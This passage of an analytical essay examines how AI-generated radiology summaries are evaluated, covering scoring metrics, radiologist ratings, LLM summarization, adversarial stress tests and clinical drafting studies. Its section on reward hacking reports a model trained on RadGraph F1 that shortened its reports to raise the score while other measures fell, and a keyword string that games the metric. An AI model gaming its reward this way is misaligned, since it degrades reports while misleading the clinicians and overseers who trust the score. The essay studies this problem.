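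The organizers ranked them by RadGraph F1, which uses the RadGraph comparison as a test score. The CheXpert categories are specific to chest X-rays, so a checker built on them cannot score a head CT report. RadGraph can at least produce a score, although it was also trained on chest X-ray reports. The overview doesn't report how accurate it is on CT and MR reports.

The best RadGraph F1 on the hidden CT and MR reports was 36.9. On chest X-rays, the team that led the public test scored 51.8 on that test and 42.9 on the hidden Stanford reports, so moving to another hospital still lowered the score. The ranking also depended on the checker, since the third-place team on the Stanford reports had a lower disease-label score (67.2) than the fourth-place team (69.0).

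The competition gave little support to the 2020 training method. One team, SINAI, tried reinforcement learning to improve factual correctness but did not get satisfactory results. It came fourth on the hidden CT and MR reports with a language model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The winner on those reports used a 7-billion-parameter language model with further training on radiology reports. By 2023, it was easier to improve summaries with a larger pre-trained model than with a reward for factual correctness.

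### A checker that lists errors

GREEN, which Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, introduced with Langlotz among the authors, is a language model that compares a generated report with a reference and explains the differences. It sorts errors into six types:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier exam that the reference doesn't make
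- a missing comparison

It also judges whether each error is clinically significant, which none of the earlier checkers do. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

and it is 0 if no finding matches. Applied to the opening example of the 2020 paper, the summary that denies the pneumothorax might have one matched finding (the effusions) and one significant error. It would then score 0.5. Its factual accuracy under the 2020 method is 0.89.

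GREEN learned from 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had compared. Ostmeier and colleagues validated it on 200 pairs in which six radiologists had counted the errors. They measured how closely each score's ranking of the reports matched the ranking by error count, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. GREEN reached 0.63, RadGraph F1 0.57 and ROUGE-L 0.56. (The paper's running text gives 0.47 for RadGraph F1 instead of the table's 0.57, which makes GREEN's lead look larger.) The margins of error overlap, and ROUGE-L, which the newer scores were meant to improve on, did about as well as RadGraph F1.

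GREEN's simple error count agreed much better with the radiologists, at 0.79, close to the 0.81 agreement among the radiologists. The list of errors, which a person can check, may therefore be more useful than the single number.

### Reward hacking in current models

A score that ranks finished reports well can still fail as a reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the score. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on the same model. The model writes findings from chest X-rays and is built on Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-text model. It samples eight reports for each image, and training favors those with a reward above the group's average. This average replaces the greedy summary used for comparison in the 2020 method.

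| Reward | RadGraph F1 | Disease-label F1 | GREEN | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| GLEU (word overlap) | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadCliQ (composite) | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |

Training on RadGraph F1 alone cut the reports to less than half their length. It raised that score by only 1.1 points and lowered all the others. Gundersen and colleagues describe these results as strong signs of reward hacking. Training on RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1 with disease labels and two measures of similar wording, produced much better results, even on RadGraph F1.

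Training on GLEU, which measures only word overlap, raised RadGraph F1 by 6.3 points, almost six times as much as training on RadGraph F1 did. The comparison is not entirely fair to RadGraph, because the reward was the "complete" version of the score and the table reports the "partial" one. If "complete" corresponds to the strictest version from 2022, the small gain from training on it is less surprising. Even so, the result resembles the 2020 finding that rewarding wording can bring much of the improvement in factual correctness that rewarding facts does.

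*REVA-PO*, from July 2026, illustrates another weakness of RadGraph F1. In its example, the reference report describes clear lungs, a normal heart and intact bones. A readable report with the same content scores 0.500, while a string of keywords that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" and continues with "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" scores 0.750. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, scores the readable report higher, at 0.167 compared with 0.029 for the string.

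The example shows that the score can favor nonsense, but the study doesn't present the string as the output of a trained model. In the same study, training on RadGraph F1 raised disease-label F1 slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480, while training on BLEU raised it to 0.506. Before reinforcement learning, BLEU and the disease labels agreed about 76% of the time on whether a sampled report was better or worse than its group's average, which helps explain how a reward for wording can improve the diagnoses.

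The 2020 training method combined three objectives, for wording, facts and imitation, to guard against such failures. The results don't show that this mix was necessary for factual correctness. Compared with using the correctness reward alone, adding a ROUGE reward lowered factual F1 by 1.4 points at Stanford and 0.6 in Rhode Island, while raising ROUGE-L by 1.3 and 1.8 points. But the model with only the correctness reward still had the imitation loss to keep its language fluent. Langlotz's group kept the three-part design for both of its later rewards, with weights of 0.495 for facts, 0.495 for BERTScore and 0.01 for imitation.

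The clearest evidence for including wording in the reward comes from *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, another study of models that write reports from images. A reward for disease labels alone raised clinical F1 from 0.385 to 0.514 but cut BLEU from 0.094 to 0.046. Including a wording reward from the start, as the 2020 method does, brought BLEU back to 0.081. Adding it only in a second phase brought BLEU to 0.097 without lowering clinical F1.

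## Radiologists' judgements, clinical use and Langlotz's view of the risk

The automatic scores in the two papers compare one text with another. For each paper, Langlotz and his coauthors also had radiologists rate the summaries in a blind comparison.

### One radiologist, 100 pairs

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues took 100 random reports from their test set and showed a radiologist two impressions for each, the model's and the original, in random order. The radiologist found 51 pairs roughly equal in quality, preferred the original in 33 and preferred the model's in 16.

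The paper reports that 67% of the model's impressions were at least as good as the human ones. By the same count, 84% of the human impressions were at least as good as the model's. When the radiologist had a preference, they chose the human text about two-thirds of the time. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 33 to 16 would occur only about 2% of the time.

The authors argue that a randomly generated text would have almost no chance of matching a radiologist's impression, so the result suggests "significant clinical validity". But random text is a low bar, and a stock sentence such as "no acute abnormality" would have been a more informative comparison, since it suits a normal X-ray about as well as anything a model could write. The radiologist rated no other system, so we don't know how many of the 51 ties a stock sentence would also have earned.

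### Two radiologists, 50 reports

For the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 chest X-ray reports from the Stanford test set. For each report, two radiologists read the findings and ranked three unlabeled summaries: the original impression, one from the baseline 2018 model trained by imitation, and one from the model trained with both rewards. The researchers then converted the rankings into pairwise results for the model trained with rewards.

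| Trained model compared with | Criterion | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Factual correctness and completeness | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Baseline | Overall quality | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Baseline | Fluency | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Radiologist | Factual correctness and completeness | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Radiologist | Overall quality | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Radiologist | Fluency | 17% | 54% | 29% |

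The percentages presumably come from 100 ratings, two for each of the 50 reports. The clearest result is that the new training made the summaries less fluent, because a split of 33 to 7 is very unlikely to be chance. The gain in correctness, 31 to 14, is less certain. It would be convincing if the ratings were independent, but two ratings of each of 50 reports provide less evidence than single ratings of 100 reports would.

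The trained model scored close to the radiologists' own impressions in the perplexity test, but an error like "aspiration or aspiration" may annoy a reader without changing the average perplexity much.

The model trailed the radiologists' impressions on correctness (23 to 28) and led on overall quality (44 to 39), but both differences are small enough to be chance. The authors call the raters' slight overall preference for the model surprising. It is odd because the model lost on both other criteria, and the paper doesn't explain what else the raters valued.

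The paper also reports that 72% of the trained model's summaries were at least as good as the human ones on factual correctness. This is not comparable with the 67% from 2018, which was for overall quality. The 2020 figure for overall quality was 61%, lower than in 2018 even though raters now preferred the model's summaries more often than the human ones, because they called fewer ties. The two studies also used different reports and different raters, and "at least as good" seems a poor way to track progress between them.

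Neither comparison shows that the fact checker made the summaries more correct, because the radiologists did not rate summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone. That model had achieved most of the gain in factual F1, and the radiologists might have preferred its summaries to the baseline's just as often.

The rankings don't measure harm. A summary that wrongly reports no pneumothorax can get the same low ranking as one that leaves out an old scar, and two tied summaries can contain the same mistake. The samples are also too small to reliably detect rare errors. If one summary in 100 had a dangerous mistake, there would be a 60% chance of finding none in 50 reports. All the raters were radiologists, but the main readers of an impression are the doctors who order the exam.

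### Large language models take the same kind of test

By 2023, researchers could get good impressions from a general-purpose language model without training a summarizer from scratch. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) tested eight such models on summarizing radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. Langlotz coauthored the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2024.

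The researchers adapted the models in two ways. In the first, a program found the training reports most similar to each new report and put them in the prompt as examples, with their human-written impressions, before the new findings. In the second, the researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged. Neither method uses a reward for factual correctness.

Ten physicians compared summaries from the best adapted models with those of medical experts for completeness, correctness and conciseness. They rated 45% of the model summaries as equivalent, 36% as superior and 19% as inferior. These percentages cover all four tasks, so the result for radiology alone may differ. In 2018, human summaries had been preferred two to one.

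Van Veen and colleagues also linked errors to potential medical harm and sorted fabricated information into types, which neither of the earlier papers had done. They say this safety analysis shows difficulties faced by both models and experts.

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 scoping review, argues that the study's experimental design and evaluation method call the claim in its title into question. It also stresses that a summary has to meet the needs of a particular audience. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies, describes a review of 30 of them in which only two tested a model on data from another institution or population and only one analyzed risks to patient safety. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. This wide range probably reflects differences in definitions and tasks as much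 as differences between models.

### Small changes that summaries miss

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (November 2026), Paschali, Aali and colleagues stress-tested summaries written for patients by altering CT and MRI impressions and checking whether the summaries reflected the changes. The researchers are at Stanford, but Langlotz is not among them.

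In one example, the original impression describes mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with no evidence of cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder). The altered version changes "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". A faithful summary for the patient should describe the thickening as severe and inflammation as possible. Other edits deleted whole points from the impression. Six language models summarized 300 reports in original and altered forms, and another model, GPT-5, judged the results.

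The best of the six, GPT-5-mini, missed 8.1% of changes to disease names. It missed 21.2% of changes to descriptive words such as "substantial", 22.3% of changes to expressions of certainty and 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms. When the researchers replaced the word "suspicious", its summaries did not reflect the change about half the time. The 2020 fact checker would not have detected most of these errors.

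After word substitutions, the judge found hallucinations in 28.1% to 30.1% of GPT-5-mini's summaries, depending on the prompt, and in 35.3% to 36.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Few of these seem to be invented diseases. Of 100 hallucinations that the researchers sorted by hand, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report didn't support, and only two were invented diseases. The 2018 model, by contrast, tended to leave out follow-up recommendations.

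These rates come from deliberately altered reports, some of them clinically implausible, so they are not error rates for everyday use. After deletions, GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate was only 14.0% to 18.2%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

But the automatic judge may also have missed many hallucinations. Two radiologists rated 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and in 66 of them (63%) at least two of the three assessors (the radiologists and GPT-5) found a hallucination. That is about twice the highest rate reported for the model in the main test. Paschali and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but they report that the radiologists often disagreed about what counts as a hallucination, so part of the gap may come from a broader reading of the term.

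### Drafts in the hospital

Ratings of finished summaries don't show what happens when a radiologist edits a draft and signs it. The largest study of this is *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), from a 12-hospital system based at Northwestern University. Its model drafts a full report from the X-ray itself, so it can misread the image, a mistake that a summarizer of dictated findings cannot make.

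The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using the model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote before they had the model. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error is wide, and the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no clear change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

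The radiologists seem to have edited the drafts heavily. The number of words they changed, added or deleted was 31% of the draft's length for the median chest X-ray and 63% for other body parts. Many of these edits may have been stylistic.

Report quality appeared unchanged. Radiologists issued corrections to 17 reports written with drafts and 16 written without. With so few corrections, the study could have missed a halving or doubling of the true rate, and errors that nobody noticed would not have been corrected. The blind peer review of 800 reports is better evidence, and it found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, although all raters agreed on only 61% of the reports.

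The study was not randomized. Radiologists opened the draft by selecting a template, so they may have used it more often for cases where they expected it to help. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their findings preliminary.

They also tested whether the drafts could flag an unexpected pneumothorax that needed prompt attention. The system ran in the background on 97,651 X-rays without alerting anyone. It flagged 24 of the 33 relevant cases, and in the other nine the draft stated there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain. A radiologist who signed such a draft unchanged would have repeated the error in the false summary that opens the 2020 paper.

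The drafts could also have helped some patients. In one case, the emergency department discharged a patient after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and had to call the patient back six hours later. The system's flags typically appeared within 24 seconds of the X-ray.

Planting errors in draft reports makes it easier to study whether radiologists catch them. In the pilot study *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write drafts for 20 chest CT scans from the original reports and put one to three errors into half of them. Three readers worked with the drafts or with a standard template. With the drafts, the median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the final reports contained slightly fewer significant errors (0.27 per report compared with 0.38).

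That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 30 reports written from drafts, the pilot could easily have missed a real increase in errors. One reader's average time also rose, from 947 to 1,015 seconds. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* reports smaller gains. Three radiologists could accept, change or reject suggested text as they wrote. Writing time fell by 7.8%, which could be due to chance, and report quality stayed about the same. Radiologists who accepted more suggestions saved more time, up to 27%. This is encouraging if the suggestions are good, but it also gives radiologists an incentive to accept them.

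AI drafts may improve less experienced radiologists' reports as well as speed up their work. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from AI drafts wrote reports that scored 4.36 on average, compared with 4.12 for those who worked without drafts. A senior radiologist then revised every report before the hospital used it. Such review takes up some of the time that drafting saves.

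### Langlotz on drafting and trust

Langlotz sees drafting as one of the more useful things AI can do for radiologists. Hardner (2026), in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, quotes him comparing reporting tools to the software that writes up clinic visits. He says that giving the doctor a draft instead of a blank page "saves quite a bit of time and cognitive effort". According to the article, he also cautions that radiologists should always remain in the loop.

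The time a draft saves depends on how much checking it needs. Langlotz says AI programs that detect abnormalities can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which detections are false. A draft with a wrong sentence creates the same kind of work, and that sentence may be harder to spot than a mark on an image.

In the same article, Jeff Chang, co-founder of Rad AI, estimates that the company's product for drafting impressions saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. That is about 11% of the shift, but it is not directly comparable with the 15.5% cut in the hospital study, which measured documentation time. The 2026 study by Phadke and colleagues, which covered AI-written impressions for 200 CT reports from cancer patients, is also not independent of Rad AI.

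Langlotz expects hospitals to use the time saved to cope with growing demand. In an undated interview for the Precision World Medicine Conference, *Curtis P. Langlotz’s responses to interview questions from Tal Behar*, he says that report drafting will reduce the need for radiologists, but that the growing number of scans will more than offset this. He predicts that no radiologist will lose a job to these tools and that they will reduce burnout. Coping with demand and reducing burnout may conflict, since radiologists can't use time spent reading more scans to rest or check drafts carefully.

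His clearest statement about the risk comes in the same interview, in reply to a question about how to get clinicians to trust AI that sorts urgent cases. "AI models can be persuasive but wrong", he says, so he distinguishes trust, which can be misplaced, from trustworthiness. He names four sources of trustworthiness:

- randomized trials showing that patients do better when a hospital uses the system
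- rigorous governance to ensure that it works well in a new setting
- accurate explanations of its conclusions
- well-calibrated confidence, meaning that when a system is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time

The evidence for drafting doesn't yet meet this demanding standard. None of the drafting studies above measured whether patients did better, and the largest was not randomized.

*Best Practices for Large Language Models in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024), a review that Langlotz coauthored, calls plausible but incorrect output "arguably the biggest hurdle" to using language models in radiology. It says the problem is worse because the models cannot reliably convey how sure they are. Training did not reward the 2020 summarizer for conveying uncertainty, because its fact checker treated "uncertain" as "present". The stress test suggests that more recent models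 still lose some of the uncertainty that radiologists put into their reports.

Bluethgen and colleagues recommend that radiologists evaluate these systems, that testing include potential harm, and that it continue after a hospital starts using them. Without continued testing, errors caused by an update to the model or a change in the reports it receives could go unnoticed.

### Are the two better together?

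One of Langlotz's reasons for keeping radiologists involved is that, as he told Hardner, "the combination of human and machine is better than either one alone". He expects machines to be better at routine tasks such as measurement, and humans to be better at interpretation, thinking about treatment and communicating with other doctors.

In the conference interview, he acknowledges evidence against this from two recent studies, one of difficult diagnoses and one in radiology, in which AI alone did better than physicians working with AI. He says such results are often due to "suboptimal collaboration between AI and humans".

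He doesn't name the studies, but others have reported similar results. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, although the model alone did better than the physicians. The article also cites a study by McDuff and colleagues in which physicians improved with a language model's help.

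Langlotz's explanation is plausible. If physicians dismiss correct advice or accept wrong advice, the pair can do worse than the machine even though each has information the other lacks. But this explanation turns "better than either one alone" into a prediction about well-designed collaboration, so any study in which AI alone outperforms the pair can be attributed to poor design. The claim would be easier to test if he said what good collaboration looks like. He told Hardner that "a lot of work remains" on that question.

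Huang and colleagues and Acosta and colleagues compared radiologists working with and without drafts, but neither study scored the unedited drafts on their own, so they don't show whether radiologists' edits improved the drafts. The results are compatible with radiologists correcting most errors in the drafts, and also with radiologists introducing some of their own.

Even if AI alone turned out to be more accurate on average, there could still be good reasons to keep a radiologist involved, such as taking responsibility for the report and talking with the referring doctor. But the radiologist would then be a weaker safeguard against factual errors than "in the loop" implies. Bluethgen and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, among the risks of using language models in radiology. A fluent, mostly correct draft seems especially likely to encourage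 this bias.
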